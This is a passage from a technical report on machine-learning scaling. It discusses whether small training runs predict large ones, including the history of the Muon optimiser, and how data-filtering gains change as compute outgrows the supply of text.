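Both laws fitted the measured runs almost perfectly, because the curve flattens only late in training, at budgets that most researchers can't reach. The simpler law has no ceiling, but it still allows gains to depend on scale. If an old recipe has slope $b_1$, a new one has a steeper slope $b_2$, and both have the same $R_0$ and $C_{\text{ref}}$, then the gain is $(C/C_{\text{ref}})^{1 - b_1/b_2}$. A slope 20 per cent steeper gives a gain of about 2.2 after a hundredfold increase in compute. In mathematics, both laws gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but their predictions were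 less reliable in coding and planning. Real budgets grow by much more than a factor of two. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for its o3 model as for o1.

The case for scale-dependence in reinforcement learning is the weakest of the three, and Forethought calls the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Nobody has published its compute-equivalent gain as a function of FLOP. Khatri's group measured compute in GPU-hours, which include idle chip time, and made most of its comparisons on one model size and one subject. Forethought also notes that developers value reinforcement learning largely because it improves models on tasks unlike the ones they trained on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Most existing curves show how well a model does on new problems like those it trained on.

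## Whether small experiments predict large ones

A lab that can predict from small runs how a method will perform at full size rarely needs to test it near frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu's model of AI research includes a factor for this ability but treats it as constant. The evidence suggests that small runs predict the loss of a settled design well but are less reliable for choosing between designs. Many wrong choices occur because settings such as the learning rate suit one model size better than another.

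### How a scaling ladder works

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a large developer tests changes to pretraining. The team trains a family of mixture-of-experts models in eight sizes, from 365 million to 36 billion active parameters. A model's number of layers determines the rest of its shape, so each model is close to a scaled copy of the others. All the models in a comparison train on the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200.

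The team trains its current design, the baseline, at several sizes and fits a scaling law to the losses. It then trains the candidate design at the same sizes and uses the fitted curve to calculate the compute-equivalent gain (Microsoft AI's term is "efficiency gain") at each one, to see whether the gain persists as runs grow. Changes that pass become part of the next baseline. By this measure, the released model's design was 1.69 times as efficient as the version three generations earlier.

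Microsoft AI tests at several sizes because the benefits of new methods and datasets often shrink as compute grows. The team usually measures compute in FLOP because a comparison by training time would favour established designs, which engineers have spent years making fast. The choice of measure can reverse a result. A design with experts in every layer did better than the team's own layout, which alternates expert and ordinary layers, when compared by FLOP (a gain of 1.03) but worse when compared by training time (0.82).

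That comparison used the four smallest sizes. At 150 tokens per active parameter, the largest of the four runs takes about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in the final model's main pretraining phase. All four together take about 0.14 per cent of that compute, so testing 100 candidates this way would take about 14 per cent.

### Why one size is not enough

Suppose a researcher tests 100 candidate methods once each, in runs a thousandth the size of the planned final run. Together these tests use a tenth as much compute as the final run. Two of the candidates, A and B, each show a gain of 1.1. A's gain is the same at every size, while B's grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.1}$, so B's gain is $1000^{0.1} \approx 2.0$ times as large in the final run as in the test.

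| Size relative to the final run | Gain of A | Gain of B | Excess loss with B, compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 3.7% higher |
| 1/10,000 | 1.1 | 0.87 | 1.4% higher |
| 1/1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9% lower |
| 1/100 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.2% lower |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 7.6% lower |

The last column assumes a scaling exponent of 0.10. The tests at a thousandth of full size do not distinguish A from B. Adding the two smaller sizes takes only 11 per cent more compute and reveals B's trend. The researcher can then predict a gain of 1.4 at a hundredth of full size. Checking this takes one more run of B and one of the baseline, which together use 2 per cent of the compute of the final run. If the gain there is still 1.1, the trend was an error or has flattened.

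The prediction depends heavily on the slope. If the researcher knows only that the gain grows with a power between 0.05 and 0.15, the full-size gain could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.1.

Noise is also a problem when researchers test many candidates. If random variation between runs shifts each measured gain by about 4 per cent, the best of 100 worthless methods will typically show a gain of 1.1. Many real gains are not much larger. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10.

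### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A fair comparison needs good settings for both methods at every size, and finding them takes extra runs. If tuning takes ten runs at each size, testing 100 candidates at Microsoft AI's four sizes would take 1.4 times as much compute as the final run. Developers therefore want rules for working out a large model's settings from a small one's. The best-known rule is the maximal update parametrisation, or muP, which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published in 2022.

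The rule concerns a network's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies its $n$ inputs by $n$ weights and adds up the results. The weights start out random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Developers already compensate for this by scaling the starting weights by $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, $\eta$, whatever the size of the error signal, and in the direction that reduces the error given that weight's input. The changes to a unit's $n$ input weights therefore add up instead of cancelling, and they shift its output by an amount proportional to $\eta n$. Doubling the width at the same learning rate doubles the effect of each update. A learning rate that works well in a narrow model can therefore make a wide one unstable, and a researcher who keeps it may wrongly blame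 the design.

With muP, the hidden layers' learning rate falls as $1/n$ with width $n$, which keeps the effect of each update the same at every width. If the best rate for a model of width 256 is 0.002, a model of width 4,096 gets 0.000125. The table that converts tokens into numbers keeps its learning rate, because the model looks up one row instead of adding up $n$ terms. The final layer adds up $n$ terms, so its learning rate also falls as $1/n$, and its starting weights shrink faster with width than those of the hidden layers.

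Yang's group tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used about 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model.

Yang's group warned that the rule does not transfer weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, from small models to large ones, because the best amount depends on dataset size as well as model size. Depth, batch size and length of training also need their own rules. Some developers find such rules by experiment instead of deriving them. For its later model MAI-Base-2, Microsoft AI found the best learning rate and weight decay on several small models and fitted a formula for how they change with model size and tokens per parameter.

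### Forecasting the loss of a settled design

The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4, described in a 2023 technical report. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted a power law with a constant term to their losses on its own codebase, which was not in the training data. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems.

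Some abilities did not follow the trend. On one reasoning task, models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably across sizes, and its forecast of GPT-4's loss covered only one set of methods. Comparing two methods requires two forecasts and much more precision. If excess loss falls as compute to the power 0.10, a 1 per cent error in predicted excess loss corresponds to an error of about 10 per cent in compute. An error too small to see on a plot of GPT-4's loss could therefore hide a 1.1-fold gain in compute efficiency. Some errors cancel if the small runs for both methods use the same text and tokenizer, but errors in the two fitted slopes do not.

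A ladder also needs more than two sizes. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI developer Magic lists losses of 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 bits per byte for its own models at $10^{22}$, $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. A plain power law through the first two points predicts a loss of 0.544 at $10^{24}$ FLOP. It also predicts that reaching 0.587 takes about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, little more than a third of the compute Magic used. The power law leaves out the irreducible loss, which two points cannot determine. Three points are enough to estimate it, but then none is left to check the fit.

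Small experiments have also sometimes correctly predicted which design to choose at larger scale, as Tian's group found with mixture of experts and Porian's group found with the best model size.

### Rankings that do not carry over

Evidence against relying on small experiments comes mainly from studies that compared many designs at once. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase, using models of about 220 million parameters on general language tasks and translation. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference, but a few helped, including gated activation functions such as SwiGLU.

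The Google team kept the models at about the same size, so these methods did not fail because of scale. The original gains probably depended on details of the first team's code, its tasks or a poorly tuned baseline. This is a reason to distrust a single published result, whether the experiment was large or small. But it matters more to a small laboratory, which relies on other people's results because it can repeat fewer of them.

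In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google trained ten model designs at many sizes, including mixture-of-experts models, networks with convolutions in place of attention, and a design with neither. The best design changed with size. The ordinary Transformer was not always the best, but it scaled better than the others. A researcher who compared the designs only at a small size could have rejected the one that performed best at larger sizes.

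This failure comes from testing at only one size. Testing at several sizes could catch it if the trends are regular enough to extrapolate. The ranking of training data can also change with scale, as Microsoft AI found when the order of two data mixtures reversed in a larger model. Even testing at several sizes fails if every run uses the same bad setting, as Kaplan's runs did with their long warmup.

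### How Muon went from a contest to trillion-parameter models

The optimiser Muon was first developed in experiments costing a few dollars and is now used to train some of the largest open models. It came out of the nanoGPT speed-run, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the least time, using eight H100 chips. Training took 45 minutes when the contest began, according to *Aster* (2026), which describes an AI system that later set a record.

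AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats all the weights between two layers as one matrix and adjusts them together. Such an update has a number of independent directions, each with its own strength, and in practice a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Muon gives them all roughly equal strength, so the model also learns from the weak ones. The simplest procedure for this repeatedly replaces each strength $s$ by

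$$\tfrac{3}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^3$$

A strength of 1 stays at 1, while a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33 and 0.47, reaching 0.998 after eight repetitions. The calculation uses only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly. Muon uses a faster formula of the same kind and stops after about five repetitions, because the strengths only need to be roughly equal.

Jordan reported that Muon improved the speed-run record by a factor of 1.35. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as large as the contest's model, Muon reached the same benchmark score as AdamW in 10 hours instead of 13.3, a speedup of 1.33 times. Jordan did not know whether the gain would hold in models with more than 20 billion parameters.

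Early in 2025, researchers at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found that they had to change Muon in two ways. *AdaMuon* (2025), a paper on a later variant, explains why. In large runs the weights grew too big for the 16-bit number format to store precisely, so Moonshot added weight decay. Moonshot made the second change because Muon and Adam needed different learning rates. Muon handles only matrices, so Adam updates the other parameters, such as biases.

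The mismatch arises because an update to an $m \times n$ matrix with all strengths equal to 1 has a typical entry of $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$. That is 1/32 for a square matrix of width 1,024 and 1/64 for one of width 4,096. Moonshot multiplied the update by $\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ to cancel this, and by 0.2 to match the usual size of Adam's updates. The full rule is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\left(0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}\;O + \lambda W\right)$$

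where $W$ is the weight matrix, $O$ the equalised update, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. One learning rate then works for both optimisers.

*MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot fitted scaling laws to Muon and AdamW on dense models of increasing size, and found that Muon needed about 52 per cent as much compute for the same performance. Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters out of 16 billion, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

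Another fault appeared in medium-sized trial runs for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, where the scores that attention uses to weigh earlier tokens grew without limit. Moonshot added a rule that scales down the weights that produce these scores whenever the largest score passes a threshold. Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

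| Stage | Training compute (FLOP) | What had to change | Reported gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-run, 2024 | About $10^{19}$ | Nothing | 1.35 in time |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 2024 | About $10^{20}$ | Nothing | 1.33 in time |
| Moonlight, 2025 | About $10^{23}$ | Weight decay, size of updates | About 2 in FLOP, on smaller models |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | About $3 \times 10^{24}$ | Limit on attention scores | None published |

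Muon's reported gain over AdamW rose from 1.35 times in Jordan's test to 2 times in Moonshot's, but this doesn't show that the gain grows with scale. Jordan measured time and Moonshot measured FLOP, and both Muon and the AdamW baseline had changed between the two tests. Nobody has published a comparison at the size of Kimi K2, because it would require training a trillion-parameter model twice.

The indirect evidence is good, though, because several companies have adopted Muon for expensive runs. The evaluation group METR (2026) lists GLM-4.5, a large model from Z.ai, alongside Kimi K2 as a model trained with Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses Moonshot's version with a scaling factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2. Microsoft AI used AdamW to train MAI-Base-1, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, but used Muon for MAI-Base-1's successor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

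Muon's history supports both sides of the dispute over compute. Jordan found the method and first estimated its gain in runs several hundred thousand times smaller than Kimi K2's. But the faults that Moonshot had to fix did not show up in the speed-run, and fixing them took runs that a contestant could not afford.

### Whether other speed-run gains transfer

Nearly everyone cites Muon as the example of a NanoGPT speedrun improvement that worked at larger scales, but one success is weak evidence about the others. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than a dozen others, including new ways of normalising attention and connections that skip layers, and warns that some will not work at larger scales.

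The contest has also moved further from the frontier over time. By early 2026 the record had fallen to 95.2 seconds. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* finds that most of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and only a little from faster software. If each chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the record run took about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, ten million times less than Kimi K2. Because the target loss is fixed, each new record favors methods that work in a smaller run than the last.

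Another track of the contest fixes the training text and the model, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and compete to reach the target in the fewest steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. The better agent brought the record down to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry and 3,500 at the start. The best result in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 AI models, was 2,726 steps.

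The agents often tested a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, and Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped some good ideas as a result. They also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any, although removing some harmful ones saved about 20 steps. Prime Intellect raises the possibility of running speed-run contests at several compute budgets to find methods for a trillion-parameter model, but these experiments used only one model size.

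Two tests from 2026 varied the model size. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) started from an earlier speed-run record that already included Muon, optimised the activation functions of a two-layer model, and then used the new functions in models with 2 to 12 layers. The functions helped little in the smallest model but consistently in all the others, so the gain carried over. However, they needed much more compute in larger models, which could cancel the benefit.

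*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a refinement of Muon from *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). The refinement weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Xin first compared both versions of Muon with the same settings, as most such comparisons do, and then tuned each one separately, using 81 runs on a single GPU in total. The gaps are the refinement's advantage in bits per byte.

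| Active parameters (millions) | Gap with the same settings | Gap after tuning both | Share that survives tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

With the same settings, the refinement had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52 in the smallest model. Fully tuning the learning rate and weight decay reduced the gain to 1.03, so most of the original advantage came from a setting that happened to suit the refinement better than the baseline.

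The two ladders also have opposite trends. With the same settings, the method's advantage shrinks as models grow, because those settings hurt the baseline less at larger sizes, but after tuning the advantage increases with size. A researcher who trained at all three sizes without retuning would have correctly concluded that the small-scale gain was misleading, but would also have wrongly concluded that the method matters less in larger models.

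Xin also checked whether the best settings could be predicted. The trend from the two smaller models overestimated the best weight decay for the third by 30 to 50%. Using the predicted settings made the baseline worse by 0.0014 bits per byte and the refinement worse by 0.0020, while the gap between them with the best measured settings was only 0.0051. Using predicted settings for both changes the gap only slightly, to 0.0045. If a researcher tuned only one version at the larger size and extrapolated the other's settings, the gap would be 0.0031 with the baseline tuned or 0.0065 with the refinement tuned.

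These models are very small, and the largest took less than $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to train. Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes, and some of the best settings lay outside the range tested. Xin did not have the compute to train a fourth size, with 51 million active parameters, which would have shown whether the advantage keeps growing.

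## Whether data-curation gains found in small runs hold in large ones

Better training text gave a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, but this was measured in runs of at most $10^{19}$ FLOP. If the gain shrinks in larger runs, better data explains less of the progress of leading models than small experiments suggest. Small runs rank corpora well when text is plentiful, but their rankings can be wrong for a run that needs more text than a strict filter leaves, because the best filter becomes looser as compute outgrows the supply of text.

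### How a quality filter works

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Developers first apply simple rules that remove spam and pages with little real text. A classifier then gives each remaining document a quality score, and developers keep the highest-scoring share.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared many such filters in *DataComp-LM*. The best was fastText, a simple classifier that works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text (instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations), and half were random web pages that had passed the simple rules. The choice of good examples mattered a lot. On 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, models scored 41.0 with these examples and 35.7 with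 Wikipedia articles. Keeping the top 10 per cent of documents also worked better than keeping 15 per cent (39.8) or 20 per cent (38.7).

Together, the filtering steps reduced a pool of 240 trillion tokens to a corpus of 3.8 trillion, called DCLM-Baseline. That is plenty for a model with 7 billion parameters, which needs about 140 billion tokens at the usual 20 per parameter. At the same ratio, a $10^{26}$ FLOP run needs about 18 trillion tokens, so it would have to use DCLM-Baseline nearly five times. A model learns less from each repetition and eventually starts to memorise the text. The developer therefore has to choose between training on better text many times and training on worse text once or twice.

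### Rankings when text is plentiful

*DataComp-LM* is also a benchmark. Participants build a corpus from the shared pool and train a model on it with a fixed recipe, at one of five scales from $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. To test whether small runs predict large ones, *DataComp-LM* compares the scores of ten curation methods at three smaller scales with their scores at $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

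| Parameters in the small run | Compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Correlation with scores at $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | $2.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 26 | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 240 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | $9.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 740 | 0.982 |

A test with less than a hundredth of the compute of the largest run in the comparison, which takes 3,700 H100 hours, separates good corpora from bad ones. The test is less reliable for choosing between close candidates, because a correlation of 0.838 leaves about 30 per cent of the variation in the larger runs unexplained.

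The benchmark also never tests a shortage of text. At every scale, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on, so even a filter that keeps 2 per cent leaves enough for one pass. The correlations therefore show that rankings hold for larger models, but not that they hold when models train on the same text repeatedly. The same limit applies to the tenfold compute gain claimed for DCLM-Baseline and to the threefold spread among most other web corpora, since Gundlach and colleagues took both figures from this benchmark. They caution that ever larger runs may need lower-quality text.

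### The warning from image-text models

This problem appeared earlier in models that learn to match pictures with captions, because developers often train them on the same data dozens of times. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, started from 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter keeps only the pairs whose picture and caption an existing model scores as similar, about 10 per cent of the total.

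In a run that processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered set beat the raw one by 7.5 per cent in average accuracy over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million pairs, by which point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, raw data did better. The best filtering threshold also depended on compute. Of the levels tested, keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent worked best in runs of 32 million pairs and worst in runs of 640 million, where looser filters did better.

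They explain this with a half-life. Good data starts out more useful than poor data, but its usefulness halves after a certain number of repetitions, until unseen poor data becomes the better choice. The point where this happens may not carry over to data pools of other sizes, since this kind of training compares each picture with many captions, and a pool twice as large offers four times as many comparisons. Language models also rarely make more than three or four passes over their text.

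### Raw web text against five filters

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case for text, in which compute is unlimited. They defined the value of a corpus $D$ as the lowest loss that any model size $M$ and any number of training steps $N$ can reach with it:

$$L^{*}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\; \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure and $\ell$ is the loss on held-out text. Training many times on all 240 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM pool would be impossible, so the researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered each one, which kept the raw and filtered corpora in the same proportion.

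| Filter applied to the smallest sample | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition within a document | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these rules and similar ones) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

As compute grew, raw text went from the worst of six training corpora to the best. The other five corpora were filtered. The experiments used dense models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, with weight decay and training length tuned. Even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes, the smallest model still did much worse on raw text than on four of the five filtered corpora. At 330 million parameters and above, raw text beat all five once training was long enough. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on raw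 text reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

This is surprising because more than 70 per cent of the raw text fails the English filter, while all three test sets were in English. Raw text still did better when DCLM-Baseline was increased from 14 million tokens to 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had. The increase was meant to test whether DCLM-Baseline had done badly only because 14 million tokens is too few for any model.

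They then deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and extra web documents with the words in random order. The 15-million-parameter model got worse with any amount of shuffled text. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss with shuffled documents added than with the clean sample alone, even when there was several times more shuffled text than clean text. Only the largest dose, eight times the sample, had not yet lowered the loss below that of the clean sample when training ended. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the words go together. The gain disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model cannot yet distinguish shuffled text from normal text.

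Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a very simple network that passes its input through a middle layer of width $r$. They treat each kind of text as a separate task with its own inputs. The lowest error the network can reach is then

$$\sum_{j > r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the patterns in all the tasks together, from strongest to weakest. A network that is wide enough for every pattern learns the good text perfectly well alongside the junk. In a narrower one, patterns from the junk take up room that patterns from the good text need.

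Text that contradicts the facts could still do lasting harm. The researchers searched the crawl for documents related to exam questions on four subjects, and a language model judged whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting documents were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones. Astronomy had 2.03 supporting and 0.14 contradicting documents per question. If a large model gave answers in those proportions, it would be right about 94 per cent of the time, and filtering out every contradicting document could lower its loss on the answer by only about 0.07.

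### When no filter would win

Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with RefinedWeb at larger sample sizes to see how the crossing point moves with the amount of text. A 1-billion-parameter model did better on raw text after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion tokens. So 15 times as much text raised the compute needed to reach the crossing point by a factor of about 150, from $4 \times 10^{18}$ to $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Larger models needed fewer passes, and an 80-million-parameter model never reached the crossing point on the largest sample.

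The researchers extrapolated these results to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, fixing either the training text at 600 tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek-V4, or the number of passes at four. Both extrapolations put the crossing near $10^{30}$ FLOP, which implies a dense model with about 17 trillion parameters in the first case and about 170 trillion in the second. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs have used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030.

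The figure of $10^{30}$ is uncertain. The two lines fit the data very well, but the projection extends them from 10 billion tokens to 24,000 times as many. The loss sometimes rose again after more than 100 passes over the data, so the lines may not cross in some cases. The projection also compares raw text only with RefinedWeb, not with stricter or looser filters.

The experiments cover only standard pretraining with dense models, without a curriculum, which changes the mix of text during a run, or extra weight for some documents. The researchers suspect that mixture-of-experts models may need more carefully chosen text. Web crawls now contain more AI-generated text than the pre-2023 pages in the pool, and nobody knows whether that helps or hurts.

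### Filtered text repeated ten times

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, NeurIPS, 2025) reported a more favourable result for filtering. It compared models trained on the same total number of tokens, either from ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, which is roughly the top tenth of RefinedWeb by classifier score, or from one pass over a RefinedWeb set ten times as large. The models trained on filtered text did better at every compute budget tested, over several orders of magnitude. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which takes about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

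The result depends on weight decay, which limits memorisation. With the default setting, the largest model scored 0.550 on the benchmark after one pass over filtered text, but 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth of that text. Doubling the weight decay raised the second score to 0.523. Fang and colleagues suggest increasing weight decay with the square root of the number of passes.

When text is much scarcer than compute, they expect strict filtering to hurt, with many passes over DCLM-Baseline doing worse than a couple of passes over RefinedWeb.

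They also found that the share of near-duplicates in a corpus can rise as the corpus grows, which small experiments can miss. Near-duplicates made up 33 per cent of the documents in a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of the crawl, and 83 per cent in a version built from 20 times as many files. A random sample for a small run contains few of these copies. When the researchers sampled in a way that preserved the full corpus's duplicates, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 44.4 to 34.1. A researcher who tests a corpus on a random sample may therefore overestimate how well it will work in a run that uses all of it.

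### Why the two results differ

Fang and colleagues asked which text makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute, while Mohri and colleagues gave each corpus as much compute as it could use. Both found that filtered text does better at low compute.

Fang's runs were also far from the point where Mohri's results would predict a reversal. Mohri's four-pass projection implies that the compute at which the reversal occurs grows roughly as the square of the amount of text. A crawl large enough to yield 252 billion RefinedWeb tokens has about 1.9 trillion tokens, which puts the reversal near $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 2,500 times the compute of Fang's largest run. This calculation is rough, and Fang and colleagues did not test raw text.

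The groups also measured success differently. Fang and colleagues used benchmark scores, and the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline tends to select text that resembles questions and clear explanations, as many benchmarks do. Mohri and colleagues mainly used loss on three other corpora, and found roughly the same trends on three benchmarks, but with much more noise.

The number of passes a frontier run would make over each corpus gives an idea of what the two results predict for that run. The table assumes the DataComp-LM pool is the only source of text.

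| Run | Tokens needed | Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Passes over RefinedWeb | Passes over raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.8 trillion | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter | 18 trillion | 5 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter | 100 trillion | 26 | 3 | 0.4 |
| $10^{28}$ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter | 1,000 trillion | 260 | 32 | 4 |

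Fang's result supports strict filtering in the first two rows, where the model sees the filtered text at most five times. In the third row, the model would see it 26 times, which is more than Fang and colleagues tested, and they would expect a looser filter to work better. Mohri's projection still favours some filtering there, because $10^{26}$ FLOP is far below $10^{30}$. Together, the two studies suggest a filter of medium strictness for a current frontier run with many tokens per parameter. Developers have newer crawls, code and licensed text, so they make fewer passes over the filtered text than these figures imply.

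A small laboratory can study this trade-off cheaply by shrinking the corpus along with the run. All of Mohri's experiments took a little over 20,000 H200 hours, or about $60,000 at $3 an hour. But the laboratory would have to think to test for scarcity, because a small run on a full-sized corpus never runs out of text.

### How the value of repetition changes with model size

Both results depend on how much a model can still learn from text it has already seen. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured this with dense models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They converted repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. If a model with $N$ parameters makes $r$ extra passes over a corpus of $D$ tokens, the extra passes are worth

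$$R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} \approx 56{,}000 \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-0.42} N^{-0.41}$$

fresh copies of the corpus. $R^{*}$ is the most that any amount of repetition can add, and it falls as models grow. The next table applies the formula to Fang's comparison, in which a model makes ten passes and trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total. The last column is the ratio of ten fresh copies to the value of the ten passes. It shows roughly how much more useful each filtered token has to be than a token from a corpus ten times as large.

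| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Value of ten passes, in fresh copies | Advantage needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 12.6 billion | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 100 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.5 | 6.7 |

By this estimate, a strict filter that is easily worth using in a small run needs more than five times the advantage per token to be worth using in a frontier run. That would explain why Fang's filtered text did better at 12.6 billion parameters, without implying that it would do better at a trillion.

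The last three rows extrapolate well beyond the measured models, and the exponents have wide margins of error. When Qin and colleagues fitted the law only to models of up to 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger, the predictions were typically off by about 8 per cent. An error that size can correspond to more than a doubling of compute, so the law is better for seeing the trend than for choosing between two similar filters. The measurements alone took more than 250,000 H100 hours, over ten times the chip time of Mohri's study.

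### Mixture-of-experts models

Repeated training text harms mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, keeping the total number of tokens fixed and varying how often the text repeated. Performance began to decline at about eight repetitions for the dense models and at four for the mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts models still did better than the dense ones at 16 repetitions but worse at 32.

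The damage from repetition depended on total rather than active parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters was affected about as much as mixture-of-experts models with 158 million and 244 million parameters in total, of which only 80 million were active. This seems to be because the router's choices settle early. After a tenth of the training, it already sent 60 per cent of tokens to the same top expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95 per cent. Each expert is therefore trained on a small, nearly fixed share of the text again and again.

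Jha and colleagues also tested filtering directly in models with 80 million active parameters. One pass over raw text beat 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline text, and they think a medium filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both. For any equal number of passes, filtered text was still better. Their result is compatible with Fang's because Fang and colleagues stopped at ten passes.

However, Fang's remedy of changing the weight decay had almost no measurable effect in Jha's experiments. Dropout worked much better, and with strong settings the mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. No remedy made repeated text as good as fresh text. Since the largest open models are mixtures of experts with a trillion or more total parameters, their developers have more reason to loosen a filter than the results for dense models suggest.

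### Rewriting text instead of repeating it

Developers can also have a language model rewrite each document, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found that the best share of rewritten text grows with compute, from under 10 per cent at $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to 32 per cent at $10^{22}$.

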